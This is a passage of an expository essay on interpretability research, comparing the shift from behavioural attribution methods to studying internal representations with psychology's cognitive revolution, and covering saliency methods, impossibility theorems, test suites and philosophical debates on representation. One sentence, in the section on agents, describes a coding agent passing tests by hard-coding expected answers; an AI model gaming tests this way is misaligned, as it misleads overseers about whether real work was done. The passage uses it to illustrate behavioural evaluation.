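# From explaining behaviour to interpreting representations: the cognitive turn in interpretability research

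## What is the cognitive turn in interpretability?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. A network computes with a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts, example by example, until the outputs are right. Because nobody sets these numbers by hand, engineers can write down every multiplication a network performs and still be unable to say why it answers as it does. Through much of the 2010s, the best-known interpretability methods related a network's outputs to its inputs. Many researchers now study what the network's internal states represent and which procedure the network runs on them. Some of them compare this change to the one in psychology around 1960. Cognitive science, which explains what people and animals do by mental representations and processes, then displaced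 behaviourism, which explained it by their circumstances and past rewards. The term "cognitive turn" refers to the shift in interpretability and draws on this comparison.

A language model is a network trained to continue text, and a good one continues "36 + 59 =" with "95". Someone who wants that answer explained might want to know any of three things. The first is which parts of the input mattered. They could find out by changing the 6 to a 7, or the plus to a minus, and seeing whether the answer changes. Saliency methods, which score each piece of the input by its influence on the output, automate a version of this. The second is what the network represents on the way to the answer, such as whether some internal state stands for "the last digits are 6 and 9" or "the total is somewhere in the nineties". The third is which procedure the network follows, since at least three would produce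 95. The model could add column by column and carry the one, as children learn to. It could have memorised the sum. It could also estimate the rough size of the total along one path, work out the last digit along another and combine the two, which is close to what researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported for one of those models in 2025.

Observing a model do more sums helps show how it adds, up to a point. A model that only memorised answers should fail on long unfamiliar numbers, and a model that estimates should produce near misses. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from behaviour alone and which other methods to use when it isn't enough.

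### Inside a language model

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds a constant to each result and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function:

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list coming in, $W$ and $b$ are the learned numbers, and $h$ is the list going out. Once training ends, $W$ and $b$ are fixed, and only the values in $h$, called activations, change with the input. A list of $n$ numbers is also a point in $n$-dimensional space, so researchers speak of activation vectors and directions in activation space. They call a single entry of $h$ a neuron or unit, and a hidden unit if it sits between the input and the output.

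Today's language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, go through the steps. The model first cuts its text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments: a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token then gets a vector, which the model learned in training, and a stack of blocks revises the vectors one block at a time. A block has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came up before. A feed-forward layer, much like the one in the formula above, then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Leaving aside some rescaling, each adds its output to what is already there:

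$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(x)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the sum 36 + 59, the model has to produce its answer at the position of the equals sign, and only attention can bring information about the two numbers there. So anything the model works out about the answer must be in the residual stream at that position, in some form, by the last layer.

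At the top of the stack, a final set of weights turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The main stage of training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. (Developers later train models further on instructions, human ratings and reasoning problems.) The main stage does not specifically reward addition, so a model that can add learned its method because the method made some text easier to predict.

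Much of cognitive science follows David Marr, a vision scientist and the author of *Vision* (1982), who held that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. One of his examples was a cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine writes numbers and which steps it takes. For instance, it might use decimal digits, add the last ones first, and carry. These two choices depend on each other, since carrying suits decimal digits but not Roman numerals. The level of implementation covers what the machine is made of, such as toothed wheels or transistors.

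The top and bottom levels of a language model look easy, because engineers wrote the training objective and understand both the chips and the matrix multiplications. But nobody designed the middle level, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that people keep failing to predict what a model will be able to do from the other two levels.

### From Skinner to information processing

Behaviourists had reasons for leaving inner processes out of their explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the doctrine in its fullest form as three claims: psychology studies behaviour, not an inner mind; the sources of behaviour are in the environment, so explanations need no ultimate appeal to inner processes; and any mental terms in a theory should be replaced by behavioural ones.

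The American psychologist B. F. Skinner argued for the programme at length in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (Skinner, 1950). He counted as a "theory" any explanation that appeals to events somewhere else, at another level of observation and in different terms. These events included nerve connections, expectations and the invented entities of what he mockingly called the Conceptual Nervous System. He did not deny that such events might occur, but he objected that appealing to them postpones the explanation. A psychologist who says that an animal acts as it does because it expects food must then explain the expectation, which is at least as hard. The feeling of having explained something also discourages the search for the conditions that change the behaviour. Skinner proposed instead to measure the rate at which an animal repeats a response. This rate rises as the animal learns and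 falls as it unlearns, smoothly enough that nobody needs to average over animals, and a pigeon could keep up four or five thousand responses an hour for as long as fifteen hours. With data like that, he thought, psychologists would feel little need for hidden "bonds". Chapter 3 of his 1953 textbook, *Science and Human Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation), grants that inner states exist and objects only that they are "not relevant in a functional analysis".

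Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes at Berkeley, usually gets the credit for the first challenge to this programme. In 1946 he and his colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered a fan of straight paths, the "sunburst" maze. Many rats took a path that pointed towards the food, which would be surprising if they had learned only a sequence of turns. Two years later Tolman wrote that the brain turns incoming signals into a "tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment", and contrasted this with his rivals' view of the brain as a telephone switchboard.

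This story is less certain than it sounds. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* notes that textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, whose results are mixed enough that some researchers have wanted to drop the concept. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman never left behaviourism. His contemporaries took the maps as metaphors. Tolman hardly mentioned them in the remaining twelve years of his career, and he continued to insist that his models were only an aid to thinking. On this reading, the 1948 article was part of a dispute among behaviourists over how much psychology should borrow from physiology. Some of Tolman's wording counts against this reading, since he wrote that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore replies that by then Tolman used "field map" to mean a kind of diagram that laid out the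 factors behind a decision.

The lasting attack on behaviourism came from linguistics, in Chomsky's (1959) *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, which criticised Skinner's attempt to explain speech by stimuli and reinforcement. Chomsky accepted that inputs and outputs are the only data anyone has without independent evidence from the nervous system, although people often remember the review as a protest against looking only at them. He objected to how simple Skinner took the function between them to be. He wrote that one would expect predicting the behaviour of a complex organism "(or machine)" to require knowledge of its internal structure as well as of what stimulates it.

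Chomsky's best example is a person looking at a painting. If the person says "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the painting controlled the response. But the person might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Hanging too low", and Skinner would then have to name a different property. Nobody can identify the controlling stimulus until the person speaks, so the explanation predicts nothing, and the "stimulus" is now something in the speaker's head. Chomsky added that people constantly understand sentences that are new to them and don't resemble familiar ones in any simple way. He concluded that each speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates sentences, and that linguists should work out what that grammar is before asking what causes a particular remark.

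Computers then gave psychologists a way to describe what such inner machinery might be like. For *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while solving puzzles, including an addition problem with letters in place of digits, and wrote programs meant to go through the same steps. Keller and Eisenmann recall that the early cognitive scientists thought behaviourism was insufficient, and also thought neuroscience was premature because recordings from neurons would help little until someone knew which algorithm the neurons were carrying out.

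### Davies and Khakzar's proposal

In August 2024, the computer scientists Adam Davies of the University of Illinois and Ashkan Khakzar of Oxford applied this history to neural networks in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They claim that most deep-learning research makes the behaviourist assumption that studying what models do is enough to understand their abilities, limits and risks. They also class as behaviourist the methods that explain single outputs after the fact, either by crediting parts of the input or by finding what changes to the input would change the output. They contrast these methods with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network much as one might a compiled program. Davies and Khakzar argue that mechanistic interpretability is now ready to do for deep learning what the cognitive revolution did for psychology.

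In their account, the turn began with a change in the models. Earlier networks mostly sorted inputs into predefined classes, so the natural question was why an input received a particular label. Foundation models are trained on large amounts of unlabelled data and then put to many uses, which makes people wonder what the models have learned.

Davies and Khakzar divide the study of a network's internals into two kinds. *Semantic interpretation* is the study of which properties a network represents and uses. Its methods include searching for the inputs that most strongly activate a single neuron, training small models called probes to predict a property from the activations, and breaking activations down into features that nobody labelled in advance. *Algorithmic interpretation* is the study of which operations the network performs on its representations, mostly by isolating circuits, the parts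 of a network that carry out a particular operation. In the sum, a semantic finding would be that the residual stream at the equals sign carries the last digit of the total, and an algorithmic finding would be that particular components compute that digit from the 6 and the 9.

They made the division partly because the existing label was ambiguous. "Reverse engineering" clearly covers the search for algorithms, but it may not cover checking whether a model encodes a concept the researcher has chosen, such as "noun". In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. This seems to describe only the algorithmic half, yet they report that many researchers now count probing as mechanistic too.

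The other reason is Marr's levels of analysis, which earlier authors had applied to machine learning by describing the learning process: the goal is to maximise reward, the algorithm is the training algorithm, and the implementation is the choice of architecture and settings. Davies and Khakzar reply that this does not describe the trained network. Calling the network's activations the representation and a complete run from input to output the algorithm does not explain how a network does sums, because the same description fits every network. Semantic and algorithmic findings together would give some content to Marr's middle level, that of representation and algorithm.

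The line between the two halves is not sharp, because an algorithm needs something to operate on, and showing that a network *uses* a property already means saying something about what the property does in the computation. Researchers also disagree about which level some methods belong to. Keller and Eisenmann put the study of single neurons at Marr's level of implementation, while Davies and Khakzar treat it as semantic interpretation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them look more like pieces of hardware that several representations share. Semantic interpretation would clearly be the right category if each neuron stood for one concept.

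### How far the parallel goes

Skinner objected to inner explanations in principle, so better instruments would not have changed his mind. Few people in machine learning defend the corresponding view about networks. Teams that publish benchmark scores leave out the model's insides because scores are easy to produce and compare, and can be obtained even when a company keeps the weights private. They need not think the insides are irrelevant. Davies and Khakzar use "assumption" for both a doctrine like Skinner's and a habit of leaving out the insides. In machine learning it seems to be mostly a habit, which better tools could change without anyone having to give up a principle. The methods they call behaviourist also do not rely strictly on behaviour. Class Activation Mapping, which they mention, uses a network's internal activations to mark the parts of an image that mattered. It resembles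 behaviourism in the kind of answer it gives, which is about the input rather than the network's internal workings.

A larger difference is that interpretability researchers can directly observe the system they study. Chomsky had to infer a speaker's grammar from what speakers say and accept. Brain scanners have only partly solved this problem. By Keller and Eisenmann's figures, a typical functional MRI reading averages over 27 cubic millimetres of tissue, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Anyone who has a network's weights can read every activation exactly. They can also overwrite an activation and rerun the same input, changing nothing else, as often as they like. In that respect, a better comparison is neuroscience with perfect instruments. Keller and Eisenmann note that a linear probe is essentially multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use to decode information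 from brain scans.

Researchers can measure an entry of a vector exactly, as 0.83 for instance, but the claim that the vector represents "the last digit is 5" is a hypothesis they must defend, just as Tolman had to defend his maps. Skinner's objection also still applies despite this better access to inner states. He held, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 6*, that even an *observed* inner cause explains no behaviour until someone has explained the cause. If researchers find the state that makes a model write 95, one can still ask why the model has that state, and the answer must lie in its training, the nearest thing a network has to a history of reinforcement. That demand is fair, but finding the state is still useful. Two models can do equally well on the sums in their training data while using different procedures, and then give different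 answers to sums that neither has seen. Someone who knows the procedures can predict which sums those will be.

The order of events is also different, because the people who trained the early networks examined their internal workings almost at once. Several of those people were cognitive scientists. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Colin as English or as young. Hinton made all the information about the person pass through six hidden units, and after training he inspected the weights leading into them. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the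 family. The network learned these properties because they help in working out who is related to whom, and it correctly completed most of the four facts that Hinton had held back from training.

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, learned to pronounce English text from a seven-letter window. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activations of its 80 hidden units for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then grouped the pairings by the similarity of those averages. The pairings separated into vowels and consonants. Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network is the closest of these to a modern language model, since it was trained to predict the next word in short artificial sentences. When Elman grouped its hidden states by word, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, though the input didn't label either distinction.

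All of this is recognisably semantic interpretation, more than thirty years before anyone announced a revolution. Grouping activations shows that a distinction is present in them but not whether the network uses it, a weakness that later work on probes tried to fix. Hinton's evidence is somewhat better, because his network could tell people apart only through those six units.

Davies and Khakzar write that the two styles "emerged concurrently" in modern deep learning, citing two papers from 2014, one that computed saliency maps and one that studied the activations of neurons in image networks. The attention paid to each style did shift, though it is hard to say by how much. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database and found that papers on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine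 learning" found 23 for 2024. The second count is certainly too low because, as they warn, much of the work appeared on blogs and forums, and many authors who look inside networks never use the label. Researchers in natural language processing had their own tradition, and some of them complained that the mechanistic newcomers were rediscovering its methods. Even allowing for all this, methods that look inside networks had joined the older ones by 2024 without replacing them, whereas behaviourism was replaced.

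In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) apply the analogy to AI systems, whereas Davies and Khakzar apply it to the people who study them. Eponon and colleagues pair behaviourism with reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its actions to rewards, and cognitivism with deep learning itself, because deep networks build layered internal representations. A language model that developers have tuned with human ratings belongs to both categories, but this classification does not determine whether researchers should study the model's internal workings.

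Davies and Khakzar call explaining behaviour and interpreting representations complementary. In medicine, for example, they say people still need to know why a model produced a particular output, even if they understand its inner workings. Cognitive psychology also kept studying behaviour, and Chomsky treated what speakers, listeners and learners do as the actual data for any study of language. An account of how a model adds has to predict which sums the model gets wrong, and researchers can test that prediction by giving the model sums to solve.

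## What can behaviour alone reveal about a network?

Anyone who can run a network can change its input and see what happens to the output. Behavioural methods differ mainly in which changes they make and how they summarise the results. The best known are attribution methods, which score each part of a single input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. They include saliency methods, which usually display the scores as a heatmap over an image.

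### Dividing the credit for an output

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient. If $S$ is the network's score for some answer, such as "dog", the saliency of input $x_i$ is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the rate at which the score would change if $x_i$ changed very slightly. The software that trains networks already computes derivatives like this, so it can produce the saliency of every pixel in one pass. The calculation uses the weights, but the result depends only on how the output varies with the input. Someone without the weights could estimate it by nudging each pixel in turn.

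A small example shows how this can mislead. Imagine a network that scores film reviews by looking for two words. Let $a$ be 1 if the review contains "superb" and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ do the same for "enjoyable". The network has one hidden unit and computes

$$S = 4 - \max(0,\; 4 - 4a - 2b)$$

A review with neither "enjoyable" nor "superb" scores 0, and one with only "enjoyable" scores 2. A review with "superb" scores 4 with or without "enjoyable", because the score can't go above 4. When a review contains both words, how much does each contribute to the score of 4?

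The gradient is 0 for both words because the score is at its ceiling, and a slight change in $a$ or $b$ would leave it there. Deleting only "superb", however, lowers the score by 2, while deleting only "enjoyable" doesn't change it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The idea is to add the words in every possible order and average what each one contributes when it arrives. For $d$ features, if $v(T)$ is the score with only the features in the set $T$ present, the value of feature $i$ is

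$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Two words can be added in only two orders. "Superb" adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. "Enjoyable" adds 2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 1. The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, usually approximates the average.

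Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, which represents the absence of the features. It moves in a straight line from there to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As the input moves from containing neither word to containing both, the score reaches its maximum two-thirds of the way along. The gradients for the two words are 4 and 2 before that point and 0 after it.

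| Method | "superb" | "enjoyable" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 |

All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The results also depend on the baseline. If the baseline review already contains "enjoyable", Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 2 to "superb" and 0 to "enjoyable". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to choices like these, and conclude that every method makes assumptions. The choices are harder for real inputs than in this example. A photograph has no obvious version in which a pixel is "absent", because making the pixel black only changes its colour.

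A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, which avoids dividing credit among the parts of the input. If the network calls a review positive when it scores 3 or more, one counterfactual explanation is that this review would have scored below 3 without the word "superb". Anyone can check this by removing the word and running the network again. Similarly, a bank could tell a rejected applicant what income would have secured the loan. Usually many different changes would have changed the decision, so somebody has to choose which one to report.

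### Randomised networks and impossibility theorems

A heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph may seem to explain a network's decision only because most of the edges in the picture belong to the dog. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this using Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They made saliency maps for several pictures, including one of a junco, a small bird. Then they replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and remade the maps after each stage. If a map explains what the network learned, it should look very different once all the weights are random.

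The plain gradient maps changed a lot. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the input. For a linear network $S = w \cdot x$ and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives $w_i x_i$ for each pixel, and if the weights are random this is a noisy copy of the picture.

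In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they got more than 95% of them right, which the networks could do only by memorising. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. An edge detector, an image filter that involves no network, draws rather similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues showed why the pictures are similar for a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides the same small filter over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a plain area but changes at an edge.

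Later work qualified the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on those images, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. The map can still be wrong, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with. The test has nevertheless become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from its own new image classifier.

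*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gave a more general, mathematical reason for doubt. It studied methods with two properties that people had thought of as strengths. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the (average) output for the baseline, as 3 and 1 add up to 4 in the film example. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

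Such scores do not reliably show what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, though people often use them for this. Suppose two models each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Completeness forces the feature's score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever happens in between. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to a peak of 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, but a slight increase from $x = 1$ raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second.

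The theorem extends this to models with many features under two assumptions. One is that the inputs vary continuously near the example and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black image normally does. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with suitable piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Suppose a user then wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution score. Call the worst-case probability of being right about a model of the first kind the specificity, and the same for the second kind the sensitivity. For any rule the user might adopt,

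$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

and someone who ignores the model and flips a coin already achieves 1.

This result concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, so the scores could still be informative for the networks that real training produces, as they are for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used attribution scores to predict what changing a feature would do. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image test was severe because it treated single pixels as features, and people rarely need to know what a single pixel does.

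The proposed remedy is to test the network directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input does, and a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the network would catch over 90% of the cases where it can, with no false alarms. The theorem therefore counts against one way of condensing behaviour into a few numbers, a problem that can be addressed by observing more behaviour.

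Attribution methods remain in use, and people now check them more carefully. Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers report their baselines and other choices on a ten-item checklist. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires attribution scores to predict the effect of altering the input, and the model to have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. Gradients fail this standard because they describe only tiny changes. Deletion fails because a model that wasn't trained on text with gaps may be reacting to the gap itself, a problem that training on masked text removes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out another weakness of perturbation tests on language models. If someone deletes the sentence that an answer relied on, the model may still produce a plausible answer from what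 it learned in training.

Researchers have also applied these methods to features inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 internal features, which a second network had extracted from the activations, and then altered each feature to measure its effect. In one of two set-ups, the SHAP scores correlated at 0.26 with how much a feature mattered and at about zero with the direction in which it pushed the output. Bilodeau and colleagues' example of the rising and falling models would lead us to expect this kind of failure on direction.

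### Test suites

Querying a network directly works best for someone who has a definite question. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList in 2020 to help people think of such questions about language software. The tester lists abilities, such as handling negation, and writes several kinds of test for each. Some tests are simple cases with a known answer. Others change the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as swapping one person's name for another, or in a way that should move the output in a known direction.

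Natural-language inference is the task of determining whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the standard training data, the second sentence usually does follow if all its words appear in the first, so a model could do well by checking for overlap. HANS, a test set that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, tests whether models use this shortcut. It includes many pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then a leading language model, got about 84% right on the ordinary test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, BERT and three older models usually got fewer than one in ten right.

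Behaviour can reveal something about the rule a network follows, even without access to the network's insides, but accuracy on an ordinary test reveals little about such rules. McCoy and two colleagues trained a hundred copies of BERT on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. All hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

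### Different processes, same answers

Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* a theory when several incompatible theories fit it equally well. The ordinary test scores underdetermined which rule each copy of BERT had learned, but a better test distinguished them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a case in which no better test could exist. He was defending the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

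Block criticised the Turing Test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them in a machine. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long test, and its behaviour would match an intelligent speaker's even for questions that nobody asks. Block thought it was plainly not intelligent, because it only looks things up. Some critics answer that the intelligence went into writing the stored conversations. Even if they're right, the machine finds its replies differently from a person, and the judge couldn't discover this from anything it types.

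The argument proves that even a complete record of all possible behaviour doesn't logically imply a particular inner process. This applies directly to attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey list, among the standard requirements for these methods, that two models which compute the same function should receive the same scores. The requirement is sensible if the aim is to explain the function, but a method that meets it can't distinguish a lookup table from anything else that gives the same outputs.

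Behaviour can still be strong evidence about real machines, because their memory is limited. There are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and a small computer could store them all. There are about $8 \times 10^{39}$ sums of two twenty-digit numbers. A system that had memorised a million billion of them would have less than one chance in $10^{24}$ of having stored a pair picked at random, so if it adds even a few random pairs correctly, it is almost certainly calculating. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) defends the Turing Test along these lines. He argues that the test can be sufficient if people accept statistical proof in place of logical proof and make weak assumptions about what can be built. This kind of argument requires a known limit on the machine's size, which has to come from outside the conversation. It also requires questions that the machine's makers couldn't have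 anticipated, which rules out famous puzzles that appear throughout a language model's training data.

A network that isn't using a lookup table could still be using any procedure that calculates the answers. If two of these procedures are always correct, the answers alone won't show which one the network uses.

### Behavioural evidence without behaviourism

Behaviourism restricts what an explanation may contain. Someone who rejects it can still rely entirely on behaviour as evidence, as Chomsky did, and cognitive psychologists have worked in a similar way since the 1960s.

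Wrong answers are often more useful to psychologists than right ones. A child who writes 85 for 36 + 59 has probably added column by column and forgotten to carry the one, while a child who writes 94 has probably made a different mistake. Psychologists also use response times. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg inferred that people go through the memorised digits one at a time and don't stop when they find a match. Later theorists showed that a process which compares all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same times. The experiment ruled out many accounts of memory search, but more than one still fits the results.

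In a 2023 paper, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz applied this approach to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, using classic experiments on decision-making, reasoning and learning. It did as well as people or better on many standard puzzles presented as short stories, but small changes to the stories could cause large errors. This suggests that some of its success came from having the original puzzles in its training data. When it had to learn by trial which of two options paid more, it earned more than people did. Unlike people, though, it showed no sign of deliberately trying the option it had less information about. This result is the most interesting because it shows that the model could outperform people while choosing differently. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these findings now matter mainly as examples of the method.

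Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since tried it on a much larger scale in *COGGYM*. They converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and ran them on 50 language models. Most of the experiments concern everyday reasoning, and many use questions with no correct answer, such as how to divide the blame when several people helped cause an accident. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how well the models' average answers match people's, using $R^2$, the squared correlation, which is 1 if the two vary together perfectly. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. When the human participants were split into halves, the halves agreed at 0.92 or above by a similar measure. Larger and newer models matched people better, but they improved much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and coding.

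If a model's answers fit people's poorly, it can't be reasoning exactly as they do. A good fit would be weaker evidence, since a model trained on vast amounts of human writing might reproduce human judgements by a different process. CogGym also leaves out response times, which psychologists would normally use to narrow down which processes could have produced an answer. Response times would need reinterpreting for a language model anyway, because a standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for an easy next word as for a hard one.

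### Agents and their strategies

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by browsing websites, editing code or negotiating. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that this calls for a behavioural science of its own. They begin with two people who negotiate the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Anyone who looks only at the discount will think them equally good. In their notation, let $M$ be a benchmark score and $\varphi$ a property that someone cares about, such as an agent's strategy or its robustness. The score fails to identify the property if there are two agents, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, for which

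$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \varphi(\pi_A) \neq \varphi(\pi_B)$$

A behavioural test is then a further measurement, based on what the agents did along the way, whose result differs whenever $\varphi$ differs. Suppose two coding agents both make a program pass its tests, one by repairing the fault and the other by hard-coding the expected answers for the test cases. Their edits distinguish them even though their scores are the same.

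Cherep and colleagues count CheckList as a forerunner and find others in robotics. In one study, a simple oscillator that made a simulated robot walk without sensor input performed competitively with learned controllers on standard benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers performed much worse, while the oscillator's performance did not change. To study shopping agents, Cherep and colleagues placed software between the agent and a website, which let them alter prices, ratings and promotional nudges and see which changes affected the agent's choice. State-of-the-art agents responded far more strongly to all of these than human shoppers did.

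Their case against relying on benchmark scores is convincing, and the hundred copies of BERT support it too. They also think that studying a network's internals can't replace these tests, because findings about circuits are hard to turn into general descriptions of how an agent will act in different settings. Better methods may make this easier, but what an agent does on a shopping site depends on the site as well as on the weights, so somebody will still have to test it on the site or on a good imitation.

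Cherep and colleagues use "strategy" to mean a regularity in what an agent does, and two agents with different inner workings could share one. Some descriptions of behaviour also imply more about inner workings than they seem to. In a later essay, Block gives the example of an arm movement that counts as throwing if it has one mental cause, but might be a dance to get the ants off if it has another. "Persuading" and "threatening" also imply something about mental causes. A transcript records what an agent wrote, but showing that the agent was trying to frighten anyone takes further argument.

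Cherep and colleagues suggest that researchers use behavioural tests to find such regularities and then look inside the network for what produces them. For example, if a shopping agent gives too much weight to star ratings, researchers can test how much and under which conditions, then look for the components responsible.

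## When does an internal state count as a representation?

Suppose researchers find an activation inside the shopping agent that rises and falls with the star rating on the page. They would probably say it represents the rating. In machine learning this means little, because engineers call any hidden activation a representation of the input, whatever it does. The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that "representation" was coming to mean anything causally relevant to the processing, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the complaint and tries to define the word more narrowly.

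The meaning of "representation" matters because researchers use the word to explain what networks do. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. If every activation is a representation, this explanation adds nothing to the fact that BERT's activations led to a wrong answer. The researcher presumably means that some internal state stands for the word's part of speech, that this state had the wrong value here, and that BERT would have accepted the sentence if the value had been right.

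Philosophers call a state that represents something the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. Here the vehicle is a pattern in the activations, and the content is that "waltzes" is a verb. Later layers multiply and add the numbers in that pattern, so only the vehicle takes part in the computation.

### Information, usability and use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three conceptions of representation in *Use and usability*. A state may count as a representation because it carries information about something, because that information is useful and in a usable format, or because the system actually uses that information.

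The usual measure of information is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

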